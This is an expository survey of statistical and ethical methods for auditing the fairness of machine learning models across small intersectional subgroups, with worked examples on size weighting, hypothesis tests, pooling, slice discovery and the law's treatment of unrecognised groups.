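Even a perfectly representative sample contains few members of a small subgroup. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. If a model is right about four of those six, its true accuracy on such patients could easily be 40% or 90%. To handle such cases, Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population, which relaxes the standard as subgroups shrink. Himmelreich and colleagues think the standard should stay the same for everyone, however little an auditor knows about some groups.

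### The case for size weighting

The best reason to weight disparities by subgroup size is that no finite sample can verify a uniform standard, such as equal rates, on every tiny subgroup. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a subgroup, a random sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no members of it. An auditor can still estimate the weighted disparities from the whole sample.

Weighted disparity also reflects how many people a disparity affects. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and a lender's acceptance rate for one subgroup is 70 percentage points below the overall rate. If the subgroup makes up 1% of applicants, about 70 fewer of its members get loans than would at the overall rate. If it makes up 20%, about 1,400 fewer do. A regulator who can fix only one problem has a reason to start with the larger group. But each member of the smaller group is at the same disadvantage,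 and fairness is usually owed to each person.

The statistical argument also justifies less than size weighting allows. Sampling error grows only as 1/√share, while the permitted gap grows as 1/share. With 10,000 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and acceptance rates near 50%, the figures are:

| Share of population | Members in the sample | Largest gap allowed | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
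| 50% | 5,000 | 2 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 points | 3.1 points |
| 2% | 200 | 50 points | 6.9 points |
| 1% | 100 | 100 points | 9.8 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | any gap | 31 points |

An auditor could reliably detect a 30-point gap in the subgroup of 100, even after correcting for a few thousand comparisons, but weighting gaps by subgroup size still permits it. A tolerance proportional to the margin of error would be easier to defend.

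### Three requirements for a fairness standard

Himmelreich and colleagues judge proposals by three requirements: minimal justice, consistent conceptualization and incentive compatibility. Minimal justice means a standard must not disregard people because their group is small. Size weighting fails this requirement, because at a tolerance of 0.01 a subgroup with less than 1% of the population can never violate the standard. In New York's worked example, Native American or Alaska Native women were 0.7% of applicants, so an employer could reject all of them and still meet the standard.

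A stricter tolerance lowers the minimum size for a subgroup to be protected, but smaller subgroups remain unprotected. At a tolerance of 0.001, the minimum is 0.1% of the population, but verifying the standard then takes about 100 times as much data.

Consistent conceptualization means that fairness should have the same meaning for small and large groups. Under size weighting with the same tolerance of 0.01, a gap of 10 points counts as unfair to a group with 20% of the population but acceptable for a group with 5%, although the model treats the members of both equally badly. An auditor may know less about the smaller group, but that uncertainty does not make the model fair to its members.

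Incentive compatibility concerns what a standard encourages developers to do. When a group's gap is multiplied by its share of the data, a gap of 0.7 counts as 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 if the share is 1%, and as 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 if it is 20% (the 2024 paper misprints this as 0.014). A developer with little data on a mistreated group therefore passes, but would fail badly after collecting more data on that group. An employer could also improve its result by discouraging members of the group from applying. Taking the shares from a census instead of the developer's own data would remove these incentives, but would leave small groups just as unprotected.

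### The optimist's test and the pessimist's test

Himmelreich and colleagues sketch an alternative that keeps the standard fixed and makes explicit who gets the benefit of the doubt. It consists of two simple hypothesis tests, both of which ask whether a model reaches a minimum level of performance on each subgroup, such as 75% accuracy. The optimist presumes that it does until the data show otherwise. The pessimist presumes that it does not. So the optimist looks at the highest accuracy that the data make plausible, and the pessimist looks at the lowest. With the usual approximation and 95% confidence, these bounds are

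measured accuracy ± 1.645 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / members).

For a measured accuracy of 0.8, the margin is 1.645 × √(0.16/25) = 0.13 with 25 members and 1.645 × √(0.16/1,000) = 0.02 with 1,000:

| Members | Pessimist's bound | Optimist's bound | If the minimum is 0.75 | If the minimum is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.67 | 0.93 | Passes only the optimist's test | Passes only the optimist's test |
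| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Passes both | Fails both |

With 25 members the two tests disagree at either minimum, which is a useful signal that the data cannot settle the matter.

The choice of presumption affects a developer's incentive to collect data. A developer with a bad model can pass the optimist's test by having few records on the people it harms. To pass the pessimist's test, a developer has to collect data. If a model's true accuracy on a subgroup is 80% and the minimum is 75%, the developer needs data on about 440 members for an 80% chance of passing. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the population, finding that many members by random sampling would take about 44,000 people, but the developer can avoid this by recruiting from the subgroup directly.

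However, the pessimist's test is harsh on the smallest groups. A model that is right about all six Hispanic women over 80 still fails at a minimum of 75%, because a model with 61% accuracy would also get all six right 5% of the time. At that minimum, a group needs at least 11 members for a model to pass, even if the model makes no mistakes. The formula above gives a margin of zero when there are no mistakes, so small groups need exact binomial bounds instead. If a regulator banned every model that failed, a small group could lose a useful diagnostic tool just because it was small.

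Himmelreich and colleagues concede that their proposal lacks a correction for multiple testing. This matters most for the optimist, because a model exactly at the minimum on many subgroups would fail on some of them by chance. The pessimist needs no correction to claim that every subgroup reaches the minimum, because if even one falls short, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing on that one. But good models will rarely pass on every subgroup. With 20 separate subgroups and an 80% chance of passing on each, the chance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

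### Enough for everyone or the same for everyone

Both tests replace equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should get good enough treatment. A developer therefore gains nothing by making the model worse for the best-off group, and an auditor only has to compare one uncertain estimate with a fixed number instead of with another estimate.

But a minimum allows any amount of inequality among subgroups that meet it. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's program correctly classified 79.2% of roughly 270 darker-skinned women and 100% of lighter-skinned men. It would have passed even the pessimist's test for the women with a minimum of 70%. A minimum of 95% would have caught the problem and was clearly achievable for that task, but no model could reach it when predicting reoffending. So someone has to set the minimum for each use, with some idea of how predictable the outcome is.

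Sufficiency also suits accuracy better than acceptance rates. When places are limited, the question of how to share them remains comparative.

### Borrowing data from related subgroups

These tests treat each subgroup in isolation, but a statistical model can combine evidence about women, Hispanic patients and people over 80 to learn about Hispanic women over 80.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, used this idea to estimate differential fairness, the bound on ratios between intersections. Splitting the Adult census data by gender, nationality and race leaves a median of 172 people per intersection and only five in the smallest. If a model accepts none of those five, the measured ε is infinite, although a model that accepts 30% of such people would reject all five about 17% of the time. The simplest remedy is to add two imaginary people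 to each intersection, one accepted and one rejected, which changes 0/5 to 1/7, or 14%. This avoids infinite values, but it pulls every rate towards 50% and uses no information from related groups.

A logistic regression does use it. It estimates a separate effect for each attribute on the log-odds of acceptance and adds them up, so it can produce a rate even for an intersection with no members in the data. However, it assumes that the attributes have no joint effect, which is exactly what an intersectional audit needs to find out. Foulds and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical version:

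log-odds for an intersection = regression's prediction + that intersection's own deviation.

Deviations from the regression's prediction follow a bell curve whose width the model learns from the data. The fewer members an intersection has, the more strongly the model pulls its estimate toward that prediction.

They compared how well each method predicted outcomes in every intersection of a test set. With a tenth of the Adult training data, the average loss (lower is better) was 0.458 for raw rates, 0.438 for the hierarchical model and 0.431 for a Bayesian neural network. With a tenth of the COMPAS data, it was 0.675 for raw rates, 0.686 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.672 for the hierarchical model. The COMPAS differences may be noise, but they are consistent with the concern that a model without joint effects can miss patterns specific to some intersections.

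Herlihy and colleagues estimate performance metrics with a penalised regression. It predicts each subgroup's measured performance from its separate attributes, a term for the specific intersection, and other facts such as how often its patients had been in hospital. The regression minimises

Σ (members / σ²) × (prediction − measured performance)² + λ × (total size of the effects),

where the sum runs over subgroups and σ² is the variance for one person. If λ is zero, the regression returns the raw rates. If λ is very large, every subgroup gets the same estimate. Cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest, picks a value in between.

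They tested this by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew a readmission model's true performance on each of 32 subgroups. They then estimated that performance from samples of 5,000, in which nearly half the subgroups had fewer than 25 members. Their estimates were much closer to the true values than the raw rates were, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older, simpler formulas that just pull each rate towards the average did nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from that pull, although the regression tended to be best on small groups.

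### When pooling hides a real effect

One of these older formulas, known as empirical Bayes, makes the risk easy to see:

pooled estimate = average + w × (measured rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / members).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance across subgroups. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on average, τ is 5 percentage points and σ² is 0.16. If the measured accuracy on one subgroup is 60%, the pooled estimate depends on the subgroup's size:

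| Members | Weight on the subgroup's own data (w) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 78.6% |
| 25 | 28% | 74.4% |
| 100 | 61% | 67.8% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 61.2% |

If the model's true accuracy on this subgroup is only 60%, the pooled estimate from 25 members will be about 14 points too high on average. Pooling reduces the typical error across all subgroups, but it can increase the error for unusual ones, which are the ones an audit is meant to find.

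How much harm this does depends on the other subgroups, because the method estimates τ from them. In the earlier example of a classifier that accepts exactly the Black men and the white women, all four intersections are far from the average, so τ is large and pooling barely changes the rates. Pooling is dangerous when a model treats one small subgroup badly and dozens of others alike. The estimate of τ is then small, and the method removes most of the real disparity as if it were noise.

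Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare health across intersections, and many use a multilevel model called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). Like the hierarchical model above, it gives each intersection a deviation from the sum of the separate effects. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 intersections of sex, race, education, income and age. The measured averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 across intersections, but the model's estimates ranged only from 34.2 to 48.1. Since the diabetic range starts at 48, pooling moved the highest average from well inside that range to its edge. Evans and colleagues warn that MAIHDA handles small groups better than some other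 methods but does not entirely avoid the problems they cause.

A simulation in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several methods on 192 intersections. With large samples, such as 50,000 people (about 260 per intersection), nearly all the methods that allow joint effects beat a model that assumes there are none. With small samples, the model without joint effects beat most of them, with MAIHDA the exception. When there are too few data to estimate joint effects, a model that ignores them can therefore give better estimates of rates, even if the effects exist.

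This makes it risky to conclude that there is no joint effect just because a test fails to find one. Herlihy and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a joint effect on errors. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and recordings of the same person tend to be similar. After averaging by speaker, they found clear separate effects of race and gender but no significant joint effect. They prefer this more cautious analysis but point out that it does not rule out a joint effect. With an average of about 26 speakers per group, it could easily have missed one.

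*Intersectionality and benefit receipt* counts MAIHDA's pull towards the average as a strength because it reduces false positives in small groups, but the pull also makes real effects in those groups harder to find. Auditors should therefore publish the raw rate, the pooled estimate and the number of members together. Readers who see a raw accuracy of 60%, a pooled estimate of 74% and a group of 25 will know that it would be worth collecting more data on that group.

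### Changing the test with the size of the subgroup

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (SAFT) changes the statistical test instead of pooling. It compares the acceptance rate inside a subgroup with the rate outside it. If there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the subgroup, SAFT uses a normal approximation. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every acceptance rate as equally likely. This calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference between the two rates, and SAFT reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

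The number of rejections needed to show that a subgroup is disadvantaged depends on the model's overall rejection rate. In a subgroup of ten, it takes six rejections if the model rejects 30% of everyone, and nine if it rejects half. If the model rejects 90% of everyone, a subgroup with fewer than 35 members can't show a disadvantage even if all of them are rejected. The paper calls this a "no-power" zone.

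The starting assumption has some influence in groups this small, but it matters less with more data. When the overall rejection rate is 30%, a fairly treated group of ten will have six or more rejections 4.7% of the time, whereas a two-sided test at the 5% level should allow only about 2.5% in each direction.

In a comparison with SAFT on COMPAS and Adult, a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the gap flagged some small subgroups on weak evidence and missed a large one with a smaller but statistically clear gap. No cutoff for size-weighted disparity could separate the significant disparities from the others. So neither the size of the gap nor the size-weighted disparity measures the strength of evidence. A significance test cannot determine how large a gap to tolerate, because that is a moral question.

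SAFT applies the same standard of equality to every subgroup, so it meets the requirement of consistent conceptualization. But like the optimist's test, it presumes that the model is fair. A model is unlikely to fail the test on a group with few records, so the test gives the developer no reason to collect more.

### Declining to predict

A model could also abstain when the data do not support a decision about someone. Models usually abstain when their confidence is low, which affects small groups most. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) reports that in the Adult data, 37% of non-white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer with the same recorded profile, compared with 9% of white people. It proposes a classifier that abstains for a reason other than low confidence.

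Their classifier must give the same yes-or-no answer to everyone with the same profile. For each profile, it tests whether "yes for all" or "no for all" is a plausible result for a new sample from the same population. If three of six people with a profile have the outcome, either answer is plausible, so the classifier chooses one that fits the evidence on broader groups, such as all women or all office workers. If 51 of 100 have the outcome, neither answer is plausible and the classifier abstains.

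So it abstains when the data are plentiful and the outcome is mixed. When data are scarce, it relies on broader groups and can hide an unusual subgroup, as the pooling methods can. It abstained on 50.4% of people in Adult, 9.6% in COMPAS and 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset.

O'Neill and Costello guarantee that the remaining answers are consistent with the data on every subgroup, but their test of consistency is very loose. On the Adult dataset, they had to lower the significance level to one in ten million before any set of answers could satisfy all the subgroups at once. In one subgroup of 103 highly educated, married, non-white women in office jobs, 34 had high incomes, but any number of positive predictions from 2 to 67 counted as consistent. Their classifier made 10, which is better than the zero made by a decision tree and a neural network but still far too few.

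The classifier was 77.6% accurate on the COMPAS defendants for whom it gave an answer, compared with 67% to 69% for three other methods. But O'Neill and Costello measured its accuracy on the same records it had used to choose its answers. The data contain 1,485 profiles for 5,388 people, an average of fewer than four people per profile, so the classifier could fit many outcomes almost individually. O'Neill and Costello leave testing on new people to future work.

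Also, a model needs to abstain in this way only if it has to answer yes or no. One COMPAS profile covers 126 men, 45% of whom reoffended. The classifier abstains on all of them, but a score of 0.45 would describe the group accurately. O'Neill and Costello suggest sending such cases to a human reviewer or collecting more information. A reviewer who sees only the recorded profile cannot tell the men apart any better than the classifier can, so referral helps only if the reviewer has information that is not in the data.

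## Do the subgroups that a search returns mean anything?

A search can return a large, badly treated subgroup that leaves the people responsible for the model unsure what to do. Kearns and colleagues found such a subgroup in the Communities and Crime data. Describing exactly which communities belong to it takes a list of 18 weights. Scarce data cannot explain this, because the subgroup contains two thirds of the records.

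### The audit of a model that was fair on 36 groups

Kearns and colleagues formed the 36 marginal groups by splitting each of the 18 protected attributes at its mean. One group, for example, was communities with an above-average share of Black residents. After 13 rounds of training with an existing algorithm, the disparity in false positive rates was below 3 percentage points across all 36 groups.

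The subgroup their search then returned contained 67.4% of the communities, and its false positive rate was 26 points above the overall rate. Three of the 18 weights in the rule defining the subgroup were much larger than the others, and all three concerned the police. Kearns and colleagues therefore interpreted the rule loosely as selecting communities with a relatively high share of Black or Hispanic officers, or a relatively low share of Asian officers.

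The published figures seem inconsistent. The paper describes the 26 points as a 61% increase, which implies an overall false positive rate of about 43%. Since 70% of the communities are low-crime, the classifier would be wrong about 30% of all communities from false positives alone. Labelling every community low-crime would also be wrong about 30% of them, yet the paper describes the classifier's error as not far above the lowest achievable without fairness constraints. At least one of these statements is probably wrong, so the exact size of the disparity is uncertain.

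A regulator who received this finding could order the developer to retrain the model with this subgroup as a constraint, because the rule is precise enough for a computer to apply. Most other responses would be difficult. A town that asked why it was on the list would get 18 weights as an answer, and slightly different weights might have left it off. The regulator also could not tell whether the make-up of the police contributed to the errors or was merely correlated with something else that did, such as region or city size.

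### Four senses of "meaningful"

Someone who calls a subgroup meaningless may mean that the disparity would vanish in new data, that nobody can describe the subgroup in a sentence, that it has no social or legal standing, or that it points to no cause or remedy. A subgroup can have one of these problems without the others.

The disparity in the communities data would probably recur in some form in a new sample. There is no direct evidence, because Kearns and colleagues trained and audited the classifier on the same 1,994 records. But about 1,400 of those communities are low-crime, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 26 points in so large a subgroup, even when a search can adjust 18 weights. The weights are less likely to recur. Many of the attributes are probably correlated, such as the shares of Black residents and Black police officers, so a new sample could produce quite different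 weights that pick out much the same communities.

The one-sentence description is weak because it drops 15 of the weights and does not say how high "relatively high" is. One could check it by measuring the false positive rate on the communities that fit it, but the paper does not report such a check.

The subgroup's social and legal standing is also doubtful. Race has both kinds of standing, but these records describe communities, and the make-up of a police force is not a characteristic of the residents. A resident would struggle to bring a discrimination claim on that basis. The finding also suggests no cause, and no remedy other than retraining.

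Splitting the data and limiting false discoveries, as statisticians recommend, address only the first complaint. A real disparity can still affect a set of people whom nobody can describe or help.

### Protecting a subgroup without naming it

Defenders of large subgroup collections can reply that most of this is irrelevant during training, because in the game between Learner and Auditor, one algorithm passes the subgroup to another and no person has to read the rule. A large collection can also protect people before anyone recognises them as a group.

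Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this approach with an imagined dispute in which an auditor, after the outcomes are known, points to a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. The algorithm may have underestimated these people, or they may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count the error as a fault in the algorithm only if a simple enough rule could have identified these people from the data beforehand. Whether the group has any social meaning is irrelevant. By this standard, the men in Kong's hiring example with US citizenship and West Coast degrees deserve accurate scores whether or not their poor record reflects an injustice.

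How much this protection reduces accuracy depends on the requirement. An unnecessary subgroup does little harm under multicalibration, where accurate corrections improve the scores. Requiring equal rates harms accuracy more, and some of the loss on Communities and Crime presumably came from protecting subgroups that nobody could describe. With too few records, an algorithm also loses accuracy by removing disparities that arose only by chance in the sample.

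Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested whether training on the wrong groups does harm. They built four datasets in which a model could learn a misleading shortcut. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but was unrelated to the diagnosis in the test images. A model that relied on pacemakers therefore did worse on the test images, and its accuracy differed by sex.

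They trained 306 models, using several bias mitigation methods and many ways of dividing the data into groups. Two of the methods reweight the training examples, either to balance the groups or to emphasise the group with the largest errors. Averaged over these two methods and all four datasets, accuracy on the test data was as follows, with "sex" standing for the corresponding attribute in the other three datasets:

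| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, diagnosis and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The differences among the first three rows are within the noise, but accuracy clearly improves in the last two because the weighting changes the share of images that follow the shortcut. No matter how a method weights the two sexes, those images still account for between 80% and 95% of the total weight. Random groups leave this share at its average of 87.5%. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowers it to half, so the shortcut no longer helps the model.

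The reply therefore holds only in part. Random groups generally made overall performance worse than no mitigation, and grouping by the attribute that showed the disparity did so in 10 of 16 experiments. Splitting useful groups into finer ones made no significant difference. That is reassuring for anyone who wants a large collection, but the split only went from four groups to eight, and these methods work differently from the subgroup algorithms, which act only where they find a disparity. The experiments also covered only one source of bias, a misleading shortcut.

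Alloula and colleagues based their experiments on a real case, in which a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays performed better for one sex. Researchers tried balancing the data by sex and altering the parts of the images that differ between men and women, but neither helped. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and that the model used them as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well on both sexes. The remedy came from considering groups such as patients with a chest drain, which have no legal standing, rather than from sex, which has legal standing and is easy to describe.

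### What people make of the subgroups they are shown

People who misinterpret the subgroups that a search returns can end up working on the wrong problem. For example, a company that wrongly concludes that its model fails in snow may pay for more winter photographs and neglect the real problem. The risk is greatest with photographs, which rarely come with recorded attributes, so the search must build subgroups from similar-looking images. Computer scientists call such a subgroup a slice and the search slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the usual task as finding slices whose error exceeds the overall error by a set margin and that are as coherent as possible, which makes them easier to interpret.

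Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people interpret coherent slices correctly. They trained a model to detect everyday objects and used two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group images on which it failed to find an airplane, train, giraffe, pair of skis or piece of broccoli. As a baseline, they drew random sets of failures. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them, and described where the model underperformed. Each of the 60 slices went to three students, for a total of 180 descriptions.

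The researchers then looked for images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. For 44 of the descriptions they could not find 15 matching images, so the figures for correctness cover the other 136:

| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions | Images in the slice that fit the description |
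|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random failures. The two algorithms' slices were equally coherent by this measure, and coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two algorithms.

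Johnson and colleagues suspect that the search creates the illusion, because it looks for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs in all weathers. Among 1,000 photographs of stop signs in snow, it will miss about 300, and a search may return 20 of those. The model failed on all 20, so snow looks like the problem even though the model does equally badly in sunshine. Checking the model on other photographs of stop signs in snow will reveal the mistake, but studying the 20 more closely will not.

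The three students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. For instance, they agreed that one slice showed broccoli on pizza, but each saw a different pattern in another. The study was small, and its results may not carry over to regulators reviewing loan applicants. Even so, a single analyst's account of what a set of failures has in common is weak evidence.

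Part of this problem does not arise with tabular data, because the search can return a rule that defines who is in the subgroup. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 data scientists use a search tool of this kind on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. The participants looked for subgroups of dissatisfied passengers, then for subgroups whose satisfaction a model often predicted wrongly. The results sometimes surprised them. Four had expected flight delays to matter a lot, but delays rarely appeared in the rules the tool returned.

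Many participants preferred simple rules that covered many of the errors. One wanted subgroups of around 10% of the data, defined by more than one attribute but not too many. That is sensible for an airline report, but an auditor with the same preference would miss Native American or Alaska Native women in New York's worked example, who were 0.7% of applicants. Four of the 13 participants found rules about "neutral" ratings hard to act on. Five wondered whether some attributes appeared in the rules by chance or through a spurious correlation. The tool found rules on one part of the data and evaluated them on another, but this does not show which of two correlated attributes matters. The study recorded participants' opinions of the subgroups but did not check whether their conclusions were correct.

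Tests of newer tools have mostly been easier than the one Johnson and colleagues set. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four practitioners in the comparison preferred the tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but this doesn't show that they understood their model better. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares the returned slices with failures that researchers already know about, although an auditor who had a list of such failures would have less need for the search. Its main measure gives higher scores to slices whose members come mostly from one known failure, and the paper acknowledges that this may favour many small slices over a few large ones.

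*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) involves people earlier. It studies errors in detecting toxic comments. The method picks out errors that seem to belong together and asks an annotator whether they share a pattern. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available slice-membership labels. However, people had defined those slices in advance, so the result is little evidence that the method can find groups no one has thought of.

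*GH-ESD* (2025) starts with a hypothesis about what makes the model fail, scores how strongly each object in an image fits it, and tests whether errors rise with the score. This reverses the usual order by starting with the description, so the test applies to it directly and includes objects that fit it but that the model got right. The snow hypothesis above would fail such a test.

### Narrowing the search

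Auditors can also make results easier to use by limiting what the search may return. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* allows only conjunctions, which rules out weighted sums like the one above. Small decision trees have a similar effect because each path through one is a short conjunction, such as "under 25, male, no previous offences".

Limiting each rule to between one and four of 18 yes-or-no attributes shrinks the search from 387 million conjunctions to 56,136. The number of records needed falls much less, by slightly under half, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. The main benefit is that a person can read every result.

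Restricting the search to conjunctions can also lose less than it seems to. The loose description of the communities subgroup joins three conditions with "or", so it is not a conjunction. But the communities outside the subgroup fit a conjunction, since they all have relatively few Black officers, relatively few Hispanic officers and relatively many Asian officers. If the false positive rate is too high inside a subgroup, it must be too low outside it, and the two weighted disparities are equal. So if the loose description is accurate, an auditor limited to conjunctions could have found the same problem by identifying the remaining third of communities, which the classifier wrongly flags less often than usual. The conjunction is also easier to explain to a regulator.

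Someone still has to choose the cutoff for "relatively few". Kearns and colleagues cut each attribute at its mean to form the 36 groups, while Debelak's tree derives the cut from the data. Sivaraman and colleagues reduced five-point ratings to "not satisfied", "neutral" and "satisfied", and some participants wanted to merge or remove the middle category because its rules were of little use. Before a search begins, choices like these already determine much of what it can find.

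Requiring subgroups to have a minimum size removes many chance findings, but it also removes small minorities. A short rule that describes a tiny group may be more useful than a large subgroup defined by 18 weights. It would make more sense to limit the length of the rules strictly, set the minimum size only as high as the data require, and report the uncertainty for small subgroups.

### Subgroups that patients and clinicians name

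Experts can also supply the list of subgroups. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) compares the groups that researchers study in medical AI with the groups that people in a hospital worry about. It reviews 73 studies of group fairness in healthcare from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, mostly defined by sex, race or age. Only 19% used socioeconomic groups, such as patients with a particular type of insurance, and 14% used clinical ones. None used disability, although many laws protect people with disabilities.

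They also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care, and the interviewees named 11 groups that might be at risk. One tool predicts when a repeat blood test is unnecessary. A clinician worried about patients who had recently bled and were restarting blood thinners, because their results may look stable while they need several more days of monitoring. Another tool reads electrocardiograms for signs of a rare heart disease. A developer pointed out that some patterns that suggest the disease in people of northern European ancestry can be normal in young Black athletes.

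The third tool predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Patients and a clinician raised the problem of limited English. Someone who cannot read the discharge instructions may take the wrong medicine and return within a month, even if the treatment went well. None of the 73 studies had examined patients with limited English. A search might not find them either, because hospitals do not reliably record characteristics such as language or unstable housing.

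These groups come with a description and usually a suspected cause, which the communities subgroup lacks, but there is much weaker evidence of an actual disparity. A developer of the third tool said that earlier versions had done worse for some patients, including those with diabetes or mental health problems. Most of the 11 groups, however, are informed guesses that Mahamadou and colleagues did not test. All three tools were also at one institution. A hospital could use interviews to decide what to record and which groups to test, and a search to look for patterns that nobody mentioned.

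Some evidence suggests that clinical groups matter. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a breast cancer screening system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration was fair across race, ethnicity and age but performed worse on subgroups defined by features of the images and the disease. They also cite work in which improving predictions for patients with dense breasts reduced disparities for Black patients. As with the chest drains, addressing a problem in a group with no special legal status helped a group that has such status.

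### Groups that the law does not recognise

If a search finds a group with no legal standing, the group's members may have no claim even when the harm is serious. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) examines two kinds of group that algorithms use to make decisions. Some are easy to understand but unprotected, such as dog owners, video gamers or "sad teens". Others depend on data or rules that nobody can interpret, such as mouse movements, patterns of clicks or the pixels in a picture.

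Anti-discrimination law covers these groups only if someone can link them to a protected one, which Wachter thinks will rarely be possible. The EU's Court of Justice has been reluctant to extend the list of protected grounds. It held that obesity counts only where it amounts to a disability, and it refused to add chronic sickness. It also rejected the combination of age and sexual orientation in *Parris*. Companies could exploit this gap in the law by forming groups so mixed that the harm to women, for example, no longer shows.

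Wachter considers several ways existing law might cover such groups and finds that none works well. Courts and scholars usually justify protection on the grounds that people cannot change a characteristic, that it is irrelevant to the decision, that the group has a history of oppression, or that its members share a social identity. People who scroll quickly through a website have no history of oppression and do not think of themselves as a group. A lender's model also involves no judgment that they are inferior, which is the attitude discrimination law usually condemns.

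Wachter argues that these groups deserve protection anyway, because the harm is the same. Discrimination law exists partly so that people can get work, credit, housing and education and can plan their lives. She cites reports of lenders that judged applicants by how fast they scrolled and whether they used capital letters, and of Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters. Applicants cannot plan for criteria like these. Wachter calls such characteristics artificially immutable, meaning that people could in principle change them but in practice have no control over them. This may be because the criteria are secret, vague or unstable, because they rest on involuntary behaviour, or because society has no concept for the group.

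She proposes that decisions should rest only on characteristics within a person's control, with exceptions such as genuine job requirements. This is plausible for loans and jobs, where people make plans around the criteria. It fits medicine badly, because patients cannot control their electrocardiogram results and few would want a doctor to ignore those results for that reason.

Wachter is writing about groups that a model uses to make decisions, whereas an audit looks for groups that a model treats badly. These may be different groups, but her argument is still relevant to what an audit should do with a subgroup that has no name. A lack of social standing is a poor reason to leave the people in such a subgroup unprotected in training, since they can lose a loan or a job like anyone else. But it does limit what they can do with the audit's finding. Wachter argues that transparency alone will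 not help people who have no control over the criteria. An applicant who learns that a model makes too many errors about people with her browser and typing speed can change little, and she probably has no grounds to sue under present law. The lender can retrain the model, and a regulator can require it to, even if neither can say what the group has in common.

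## Do the stronger guarantees change results in practice?

Retraining a model to protect thousands of subgroups takes data and computing time, often lowers accuracy, and may be unnecessary. The evidence so far suggests that a model that is fair on each marginal group is usually not even roughly fair on combinations of those groups. On tabular data, however, a model that predicts well often already has accurate scores on most subgroups, at least among the few that most experiments check.

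### Marginal constraints against subgroup constraints

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, compared two training methods on four datasets. Their own method, the game between a Learner and an Auditor, limits the weighted disparity in false positive rates on every subgroup that a linear threshold rule can describe. The other, an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, equalises false positive rates on marginal groups only. Kearns and colleagues audited the models from both methods with the same regression-based search.

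| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Effect of marginal constraints on subgroup unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Reduced it, but much less than subgroup constraints |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Reduced it almost as much as subgroup constraints |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Reduced it, but much less than subgroup constraints |
| Student | 396 | 5 | No consistent effect |

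So gerrymandering appeared on three of the four datasets, even though no one had designed a classifier to produce it. Law School was the exception, and its small number of protected attributes does not explain why, because Adult has even fewer and still showed gerrymandering.

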